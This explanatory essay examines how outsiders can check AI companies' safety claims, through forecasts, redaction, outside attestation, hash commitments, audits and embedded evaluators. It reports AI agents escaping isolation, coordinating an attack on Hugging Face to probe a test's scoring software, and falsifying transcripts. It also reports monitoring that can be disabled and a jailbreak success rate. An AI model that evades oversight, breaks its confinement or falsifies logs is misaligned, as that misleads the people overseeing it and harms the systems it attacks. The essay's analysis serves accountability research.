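Before the trial began, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that AI would more than double the success rate, from 12% to 27%. Both figures were too high. Risk models like SaferAI's depend on people making the same kind of judgement, when they infer what someone could do with an AI model from how well it does on a test.

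### Ten per cent of what?

Evan Hubinger estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, but gave no scenario, factors or range. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that, among AI laboratory staff, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. The public hears a safety warning, because people would not board a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing.

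Numbers are useful because "a serious risk" could mean 1% or 50%. But they make only the probability precise, not the harm. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people who state a "p(doom)", or probability of doom, mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts his at 99.99%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, says 10% to 20%, but also says that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports that he nevertheless called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" on the BBC's Newsnight.

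Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, rejects such figures altogether. MK.ru's *Эксперты оценили способность ИИ действительно уничтожить человечество* (2026), a Russian account of a Guardian article, reports that she considers them unscientific because nobody can verify or falsify them and because the people who make these claims do not explain concretely how a superintelligent AI would destroy humanity.

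Waiting won't settle whether Hubinger's estimate is right. If humanity is still here in 2036, he can reply that he thought survival was much more likely than not. He gives survival a probability of about 90%, while someone who puts the risk at 0.1% gives it 99.9%. Ten years of survival would therefore favour the optimist by a ratio of only 1.11 to 1 (99.9 divided by 90). If Hubinger's fear came true, nobody would be left to score the forecast. Nobody can verify a reassuring figure like 0.1% either.

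Some claims about extinction can be checked. In 1942, physicists on what became the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* describes how Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reaction could release energy faster than the air would lose it, and found that it could not. They could check the claim because it specified a physical mechanism and they knew the relevant physics.

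Nobody has an equation for the risk from superintelligence, so the nearest substitute is to split the claim into steps and estimate the probability of each. Someone might think there is a 60% chance that developers build a superhuman AI within ten years, a 40% chance that such a system would have goals that conflict with ours, a 50% chance that people would then fail to contain it, and an 80% chance that this would kill everyone. Multiplying these gives 9.6%. These numbers are invented, not Hubinger's. Critics could dispute the 40% or the 80%, and evidence on the first step would arrive well before the final outcome.

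Splitting an estimate into steps and multiplying their probabilities tends to bias it downwards, because each extra step makes the product smaller and an analyst who describes one route to disaster in detail may forget the others. The steps also depend on each other, because a society that fails to contain one dangerous AI system may be careless in other ways. The result is still easier to criticise than a figure of 10% given without any steps.

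Amodei made a more specific claim in September. According to Homeland Security News Wire, he warned that AI agents acting together could seize control of a large part of the internet in six months to a year. Because the claim included a mechanism and a date, critics could answer it on the facts. MK.ru reports that the AI sceptic Gary Marcus called the idea absurd and cited a finding by Britain's AI security institute that Anthropic's Mythos could break into only small, poorly defended systems on its own. But Amodei said only that a takeover "could" happen and gave no probability, so his claim would not be wrong even if the year passed without one.

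The formula for expected harm also fails for extinction. With eight billion lives at stake, a 3% probability means 240 million expected deaths, and a 0.38% probability means 30 million. Either number makes almost any precaution look worthwhile. Homeland Security News Wire objects that the scale of a disaster is no evidence of how likely it is. Because the death toll is fixed, the result depends entirely on the probability, which is the figure readers can check least.

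### Whether a forecaster's record helps

Those two percentages come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The participants were experts on various threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* The organisers hoped that discussion and prize money would bring the two groups' estimates closer together, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that this didn't happen for most of the risks.

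The tournament also provided a possible answer to Khlaaf. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, but the same people also answered questions about the next few years, and their record on those might show whose judgement to trust. A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

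For example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, for a Brier score of 0.95, and the experts had given it 8.6%, for a score of 0.84. Both scores are very poor, but a fair assessment needs many questions, because unlikely things sometimes happen.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines the first 38 questions with known answers. On four measures of AI progress, including the Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain why they underestimated AI progress.

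This is only weak evidence in the AI experts' favour. There were just four questions, and all of them depended on how fast language models would improve, so a single misjudgement could have thrown off every answer. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individually, neither beat a simple rule that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than the typical individual, which is a good reason to prefer a panel to a single well-known expert.

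People who did well on the short-term questions were about as worried about extinction as people who did badly. Scoring can show that someone is a careful forecaster of the next three years, but so far it gives no reason to prefer 0.38% to 3%, or either to Hubinger's 10%.

Forecasting can help constrain estimates for the steps that lead up to a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of several kinds of AI-driven harm under specified scenarios of AI progress. The difference between a forecaster's answers for fast and slow progress gives a rough idea of how much risk they attribute to faster progress. Both groups thought a major harm event was more likely than not by 2050.

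Some of the panel's forecasts can be checked much sooner. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of how long a software task AI will be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, as measured by METR. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. METR published a result for a stronger model before the survey closed. Scoring these forecasts should be simple, except that both METR's result and the forecasters' scores depend on how METR treats cheating.

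## How to support a claim when the evidence cannot be published

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser, but it withheld nearly all the evidence. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explained that over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Two months later, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called it "a big problem" that the company withheld details and just said "trust us".

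### Good reasons and convenient ones

Anthropic's reason was good, and there are others. Conversations with a chatbot can identify the people who had them. Test questions become useless if they leak into training data, because a later model may have memorised the answers. A company may also want to keep its methods from competitors. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for much stricter outside scrutiny in *Frontier AI Auditing*, but they accept that many details about safety are legitimately confidential.

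A distrustful reader can't tell whether a publisher withheld a passage for a good reason or a convenient one without reading it, because honest and dishonest publishers would both write "withheld for security reasons". Both motives can also apply to the same passage. Anthropic admits in its August 2026 risk report that its monitoring of AI agents doesn't cover all their use and that there are simple ways to disable it. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the specific weaknesses appear only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search indexes and training data. A model trained on these details might learn to evade the monitoring, but publishing them might also embarrass Anthropic.

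Readers can still ask whether the stated reason covers everything the publisher withheld. Privacy is a reason to withhold ChatGPT users' conversations, but not the error rate of the system that flags them. An unpatched flaw is a reason to withhold the flaw's location, but not the number of reported flaws that turned out to be false alarms. This check is least useful for trade secrets, because a company can claim commercial value for almost any method.

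### Redaction

The simplest substitute for full publication is to mark every cut and give a reason for it. A useful label would describe specifically what was cut, such as "two sentences naming the commands that switch off monitoring". Readers can then see where text is missing and ask whether the conclusion depends on it, but they can't tell whether the hidden text supports the claim. A publisher can abuse the method by giving the same vague reason for every cut, or by leaving an awkward subject out of the draft so there is nothing to redact.

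Anthropic has published redacted risk reports since 2025, and outside reviewers have read the full text of several. METR (2025) saw drafts of a pilot report from that year with and without the redactions, and found that Anthropic's public reasons for the redactions justified them on balance. Anthropic's report also indicated which of the company's beliefs rested on redacted evidence, according to *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report*.

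In February 2026, Anthropic issued a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work. METR again received the unredacted text (METR, 2026). METR later disclosed in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that Anthropic had cut five passages from the public version.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It opens by stating that, except where the text notes otherwise, no further redacted information was important to METR's conclusions. For a reader who trusts METR, this statement is more useful than a count of blacked-out lines.

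However, outside review is not automatic. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can request an external review of the August report. It had not done so when Zvi (2026) discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### Attestation

An attestation is a signed statement in which an outside body confirms that it has seen unpublished evidence and reports what it concluded. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a developer leave sensitive details out of its model report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. They allow this for any item that the developer reasonably believes would be against the public interest to disclose, so the developer makes the first decision about what to leave out.

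Outside review improves on redaction alone because the reviewer can ask questions. For METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and shared a draft of an internal review. During the 2025 pilot, METR's questions brought out a previously unclear point, and the work sped up some changes in Anthropic's practices. METR also interviewed an employee to verify many of the company's claims. *Summary and comments* suggests that such interviews are a good way to calm fears that developers lie about their safety tests. That is too generous, because an employee can be mistaken or loyal, and an interview still relies on the company's word.

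An attestation can't show that the reviewer saw everything relevant. A company could choose a friendly reviewer, limit the reviewer's access, or keep a veto over what the reviewer publishes. The reviewer should therefore state in the attestation what they requested and were refused, who paid for the work, and whether the company could change the text.

The review should also identify the exact version it covers. METR reviewed the 11 February version of the Opus 4.6 report and then a revised version dated 3 March. At publication, METR still expected Anthropic to update the public text and promised a new review if any change affected its opinion. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence in the March version generally clear, though more analysis would have improved it in places.

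Attestation works only for readers who trust the outside body more than the publisher. METR tries to mark the conclusions that rest on non-public evidence, so readers who trust neither METR nor the publisher can set those conclusions aside. Sceptics may also want to know that two of the people who wrote STREAM, a standard that recommends this kind of review, work at METR.

### Private test sets

An outside body can keep the test questions secret, run the test itself and publish the score. The developer then can't train its model on the questions, and it can't hide a bad result if the outside body is free to publish. METR's time-horizon tasks and Epoch AI's FrontierMath problems are already mostly private. If a model does much better on public questions than on private ones of the same difficulty, it has probably memorised some of the answers.

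Secrecy also protects mistakes in the test, such as the FrontierMath errors, which most outsiders had no way to find.

Even when an outside body keeps its test questions secret, the company being tested may see them. To test a model that runs on the company's servers, the outside body has to send its questions there, and the company could record them. The holder of the questions may also depend on the company. OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and could see most of the problems and solutions, but many readers learned this only after OpenAI announced a record score in December 2024. OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, but outsiders could not check whether it kept that agreement.

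### Hash commitments

A publisher can use a hash function to prove that it wrote something by a certain date without yet showing what it wrote. The function turns any file into a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. With a sound hash function, nobody has a practical way to recover the file from its fingerprint or to make two files with the same fingerprint.

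Suppose a developer has a test result that it can't release until a safeguard is ready. (The example is fictitious.) It proceeds as follows:

1. It writes the document *m*: "Model X answered 58 of 80 questions correctly on 3 March."
2. It generates a long random string *r* and puts it in front of the document.
3. It computes the fingerprint of the two together and publishes only that:

$$c = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

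4. When the safeguard is ready, it publishes *r* and *m*.
5. Anyone can then compute the fingerprint and compare it with *c*.

The random string *r* prevents people from finding the score by guessing. A score out of 80 has only 81 possible values, so without *r*, someone who knew the wording could compute all 81 fingerprints and see which one matched. If *r* is 256 random bits, that person would also have to guess *r*, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values.

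A match proves that the document existed in its current form when the fingerprint was published. The publication date is reliable only if someone other than the publisher recorded it, as a public mailing list can, because publishers can edit their own websites. For example, Anthropic put up a dashboard of the flaws its models had found, and a day later, on 23 May 2026, Coopersmith (2026) quoted the dashboard's figures to a public security list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anyone can now use that post to confirm that the dashboard reported 1,596 disclosed flaws in 281 projects at the time. A fingerprint posted to the same list would have an equally reliable date.

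The match doesn't prove that the document is true. The developer could have invented the 58, and the fingerprint would still match.

Dishonest publishers can also commit to many claims and reveal only those that turn out to be right. Four yes-or-no predictions have 16 possible sets of answers. Someone who publishes a fingerprint for each set can later open the correct one and appear to have predicted all four outcomes. To prevent this, the publisher has to announce in advance how many commitments there are and when all of them will be opened.

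If a publisher can never open all of its sealed claims, it should open a random sample. nocherry, a proposed system, selects the sample using a public source of randomness that produces its result only after the claims are sealed. If 10 of 100 sealed claims are false, a random sample of 20 has about a 90% chance of including at least one false claim.

### What Anthropic sealed and what it has opened

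Anthropic used hash commitments for Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that withholding details made some of their claims hard to verify, so they published hashes of 15 files. The files were reports on unpatched flaws in web browsers, operating systems and cryptography libraries, and programs that exploit such flaws. The researchers noted that a hash proves nothing about a file's contents, since the files "could be empty".

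They don't mention adding a random string, but this matters little for a long technical report because nobody could guess the whole text word for word. The fingerprints are 224 bits long, so finding two files with the same fingerprint would take about 2¹¹² attempts, far more than any computer could make.

Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each fingerprint with a link to its document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. On 17 July, Anthropic still listed all 15 as fingerprints. That alone didn't break the promise, because the deadline for a flaw reported on 7 April was 20 August.

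Anthropic has opened many later commitments. The ledger on its dashboard held 7,349 fingerprints on 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026). By then the company had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had patched 629 of them. Its findings had received 230 entries in CVE, the standard public catalogue of software flaws, and the dashboard listed 95 of these, including flaws in Linux, OpenSSL and PostgreSQL. For most opened findings, a reader can download the original document and check its fingerprint.

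This doesn't verify the April commitments. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes a longer fingerprint, computed from a document in a fixed format. Even if a flaw from April now appears in the ledger, only the original file will match the original fingerprint.

Anthropic never removes a fingerprint from the ledger, which helps guard against selective revealing. When it withdraws a finding, it marks the entry but keeps it. But if Anthropic hadn't yet revealed the finding, readers see only the fingerprint and a date. They can't tell whether the finding was a false alarm, a known flaw, or a report that needed a new fingerprint because Anthropic had edited it.

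In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 245 withdrawn findings and 202 fixed ones after the August update. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, thinks the comparison casts doubt on Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of reviewed findings were real. It is weak evidence against the claim, because some withdrawn findings may have been real and most findings in the ledger were still waiting for a fix. However, the number of withdrawals does show why each one needs a public reason.

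The dates in the ledger need outside confirmation too. Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and warns that it can be earlier than the date it computed the fingerprint. Garrity adds that Anthropic had updated the ledger only in bulk, so the stated reveal dates didn't match the days the findings became public.

Anthropic's deadlines are flexible as well. In June, Garrity (2026) counted ten findings that had passed the stated 90-day limit without being revealed (*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* allows exceptions, such as extra time for a maintainer who is making progress on a fix. These exceptions are sensible for protecting users, but sceptics have a harder time holding a publisher to its commitment when it can move the date for revealing the evidence.

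Publishing fingerprints doesn't ensure that a total is correct either. Garrity found that the dashboard's summary gave 421 patched flaws, but its ledger listed only 202 as fixed. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after finding that many reported flaws were duplicates.

The published data let outsiders test some of the claims. Of the findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated as of August, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high in severity, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic replies that maintainers apply project-specific rules. The security firms it engaged gave the same severity rating as Claude to 88% of the 1,868 findings they had graded by November. But they agreed on only 170 (56%) of the 302 findings that Claude rated critical.

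In April, Carlini and colleagues projected more than a thousand further critical flaws if early reviews proved typical. By November, the firms had rated 189 of the 1,868 flaws critical and 1,222 high-severity. These results support the claim that Claude finds serious flaws in large numbers, but they don't yet confirm the projected number of critical ones.

### Proving which model took the test

Outsiders usually have to trust the developer about which model produced a score. Cryptography may let them check. A model is a very long list of numbers, so the developer can publish a fingerprint of the list. After the test, it can publish a zero-knowledge proof that the model with that fingerprint gave the reported answers to the test questions. Anyone can verify the proof without seeing the model's numbers. Producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model, so researchers have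 mostly demonstrated the method on models much smaller than the leading ones.

Secure hardware is much faster. Some processors, including recent Nvidia chips for AI, can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to inspect. The chip computes fingerprints of the software it loads and signs them with a key that the manufacturer installed. A developer could load its secret model and an institute its secret questions, and only the score would come out. Readers would have to trust the manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly broken such protections, sometimes by physically tampering with the machine, which a developer could do in its own data centre.

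The chips are on sale, but both approaches are still prototypes when used to evaluate leading models. Brundage and colleagues judged in January that audits able to rule out serious deception by a company were not yet feasible.

Neither approach can show that the tested model is the one customers or staff use, or that the testers tried hard to draw out its abilities. A developer could test a version with extra safeguards, or run the test 20 times and publish the proof only for the run whose result suits it best. The score can also be wrong even when the proof is valid. Chen's faulty scorer ran exactly as its code specified, so a secure chip would have signed the 94.3% score.

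## Independent audits and the laws on disclosure

A secure chip would have signed Chen's faulty score, but an auditor who could read the scoring code might have noticed that it compared the reference solution with itself. Brundage and colleagues propose audits of the leading AI companies in which independent experts get this kind of access to confidential material and use it to check the companies' claims about safety and security.

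They argue that publication can't replace independent audits, because much of the evidence is legitimately confidential and takes expertise to interpret. A published report also rarely shows whether the company softened or withheld a bad result, but an auditor can look for that result in the company's records.

*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the public knows about the hacking incidents disclosed in July only because the companies chose to disclose them. The claim is overstated for the Hugging Face incident, because Hugging Face's own security team had noticed suspicious activity. It is more accurate for Anthropic's break-ins at three companies, which nobody detected when they happened. Anthropic found them months later, when OpenAI's announcement prompted it to review its records.

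An accurate audit can also give a misleading picture of a company if it covers only some of the company's systems. A favourable report on a public chatbot is weak evidence about an experimental model that staff use with fewer restrictions. An unchanged model may behave differently once an engineer connects a new tool or loosens a filter. Parts that are safe separately can be dangerous together, and a company can protect its public service well while leaving the model itself exposed to thieves. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess the whole company. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was still in testing, so an audit limited to released products would not have covered it.

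### Four assurance levels

An assurance level is a grade for how much an audit relies on what the audited company says. Brundage and colleagues define four levels and give cost estimates that they call very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, used from outside, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | $300,000–600,000 |
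| 2: moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals; samples of logs and training data; decision records; staff from several teams | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | Every model in full; any system, process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
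| 4: very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

In a limited audit, the auditor tests the system for dangerous abilities and reads what the company provides. It might conclude that it found no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A longer or more skilful test might still reveal serious abilities that this one missed. The auditor also can't tell whether staff follow the documents it read, or whether the company has systems it didn't mention.

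A moderate audit relies mainly on evidence that the auditor gathers. The auditor reruns some of the company's own tests, interviews staff about how they really make decisions, and checks that the model it examined is the one in use. This can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, though only in the areas sampled. If a company has misreported five of its 200 internal tests and the auditor reruns 20 chosen at random, the chance of rerunning at least one of the misreported tests is only about 41%.

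Brundage and colleagues recommend a limited audit as the minimum for advanced AI and a moderate audit as the near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they thought moderate audits would be possible by mid-2026, given investment in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets.

A high-assurance auditor would follow training and release decisions as they happen, and somebody other than the audited company would have to pay. Brundage and colleagues concede that when the stakes are very high, a very sceptical party, who thinks the company would take any chance to deceive its auditors, still wouldn't rely on this level. Only the top level is meant for such a party. Several separately chosen teams would inspect the company, check its chips for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. This level is modelled on arms control and could be used, for example, to verify an agreement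 between the United States and China.

Neither of these levels was feasible when the proposal appeared. To rule out a secret training run, auditors need a complete and reliable account of how a company used its computing power, which is technically hard to produce. The secure hardware that would protect both sides' secrets had been tried only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. There were also too few evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety evaluation of the most advanced AI. They put the earliest dates at early 2027 for high assurance and late 2027 for very high assurance, but both dates were uncertain and depended on heavy investment starting soon.

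So audits can already give some help to readers who suspect sloppiness, but not yet much to those who suspect fraud. Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would gain from demand for audits.

### Who pays, and who decides

AI evaluators rely on charitable grants and payments from AI companies. An auditor who competes for a company's business has a reason to please it, even if no contract makes the fee depend on the audit's findings.

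The best evidence on independent audits comes from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year experiment, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*) changed this arrangement for a random half of the plants. Each of those plants got a randomly chosen auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

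The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Pollution is also easier to check than a claim such as "the risk is low", because a second team can measure the same chimney, while the claim gives them no measurement to repeat.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, regulators or a levy on the industry could pay for audits, but they recommend none of these yet because the evidence is limited. Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, which should make them want honest audits. However, they may not care about losses above the policy limit, and the disasters that worry people most could far exceed it.

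Financial auditors have rules against depending too heavily on one client, often limiting each client to 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. An AI auditor could hardly stay under that limit if it worked only for the few leading AI companies. Brundage and colleagues also propose public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. Strict waiting periods would exclude many of the few qualified people, so the proposal would let recent employees do narrow technical work but not lead an audit.

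An auditor who refuses the company's money still depends on the company to be invited back. Standard contracts would help by preventing a company from choosing whichever auditor offers the easiest terms. Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can. They also want an official body to inspect auditors, like the one Congress created for accountants after Enron collapsed, though this would do little to reassure a reader who distrusts the government.

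### Britain's tests of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 without publishing most of its evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests that month. One was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, estimated to take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average.

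This gave readers evidence that didn't come from Anthropic. It also covered something different from the sealed reports, since a model that can find a flaw in a browser can't necessarily carry out an attack from start to finish. The institute also stated that its network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-defended system.

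With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The institute reported in its May update that a later version had also completed a second simulated network, built around industrial equipment, which the model had failed to complete in April. The April failure was therefore not a lasting limit, since a newer version overcame it within weeks.

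None of this verifies the 15 sealed files or Anthropic's claim about the number of flaws. A simulation may also be a poor guide to real attacks. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the test settings. This scientific limit applies to independent testers as well as to the company.

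### METR at OpenAI and Anthropic

After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigate. Their findings appeared in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 AI agents that were meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked, not to steal the answers, as Freedman and Hadfield and most other accounts say. A remedy that only locked up the answer key therefore wouldn't remove the motive.

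The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, all on a small scale. An auditor who relies on a company's logs therefore has to ask whether the AI system could have altered them, as well as whether the company did.

METR describes its working conditions in unusual detail. OpenAI set the dates and the questions, and left out its own investigation, its planned fixes and earlier incidents in training. The researchers had two days on site at first. After they asked how OpenAI had put the data together and pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back for two more visits, for a total of six days. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

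OpenAI could also remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says the report notes any other omission that matters to its conclusions. METR also changed some of the tone and emphasis after comments from OpenAI. In a footnote, the researchers admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators and that this affected their judgement in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions.

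Because METR is open about these limits, a sceptic can discount the report where it is weak. The report is good evidence on the scale of the incident and on what the agents were trying to do, though the team had far more material than it could read and relied heavily on AI tools that it calls unreliable. METR didn't examine whether OpenAI handled the incident well, so the report isn't evidence on that question. OpenAI published its own report on the incident, which METR hadn't seen beforehand, so neither report is an endorsement of the other.

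METR has also disagreed with a company in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger of AI automating AI research, and judged that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic's conclusion could still have been correct, but readers learned that an outside body had seen the unredacted argument and found it weak.

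### When readers distrust the official evaluator

Government evaluators don't depend on AI companies for fees, but their governments have interests too. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so CAISI ran them on its own machines.

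CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were behind American models on performance, cost and security. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the report showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

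Critics saw CAISI's report on DeepSeek as political. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI's parent department promotes American business. Eric Hartford, who develops openly available models, objected that the report raised alarm about security without finding any hidden malicious code in DeepSeek's software.

That objection doesn't undermine the 94% figure, because a model can be easy to misuse without containing hidden code. The choice of tests is more open to criticism. CAISI measured how often the models repeated misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party but had no matching test for those of the American government, so the selection could favour one side even if every score in the report were correct.

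CAISI partly answered such doubts by publishing a long account of its methods with the results. A critic can download the same models and rerun the public benchmarks without having to trust Lutnick or CAISI, but outsiders cannot rerun the private ones. A sceptic could reasonably accept the public benchmark results and suspend judgement on the private ones.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both companies were concerned about leaks of trade secrets and, when negotiating terms, sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish.

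Anthropic's terms for METR, announced on 15 October, come fairly close to the promise. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute these in public without revealing what was removed.

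Those redactions can still matter a great deal, as they did in METR's November report on the pace of development at Anthropic.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, fits this standard poorly. It is too large to need Anthropic's fee, but it has a business relationship to protect. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group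 of evaluators had argued against this sort of commercial tie in an open letter.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. It names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own terms. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. According to a footnote, this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

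Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the fullest arrangement. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI to investigate whether its models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo will publish two reports and may explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from the reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

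The rule on conversations with staff is more troubling. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but readers would then know only that information is missing, not what it is. The rule keeps gossip and mistakes out of an official finding, but it can also keep out the most useful things employees tell an evaluator, because those are often things the company would rather not confirm.

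OpenAI also chooses which staff Apollo may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR had asked developers in October for private interviews. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, but the restrictions the article lists come largely from the evaluators' own announcements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the work and approves of most of the evaluators. He still concludes that the access is nothing like an employee's and that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

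Staff may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account and says it is committed to outside assessment. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but employees who think Balesni may be right have a reason to say less to Apollo.

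On the four-level scale, METR's arrangement at Anthropic resembles a moderate audit and in some respects goes further. Most of OpenAI's arrangements with outside evaluators are too narrow to support a judgement about the whole company. Both companies chose their evaluators and offered access voluntarily, so either could decline to renew that access.

### What the law requires

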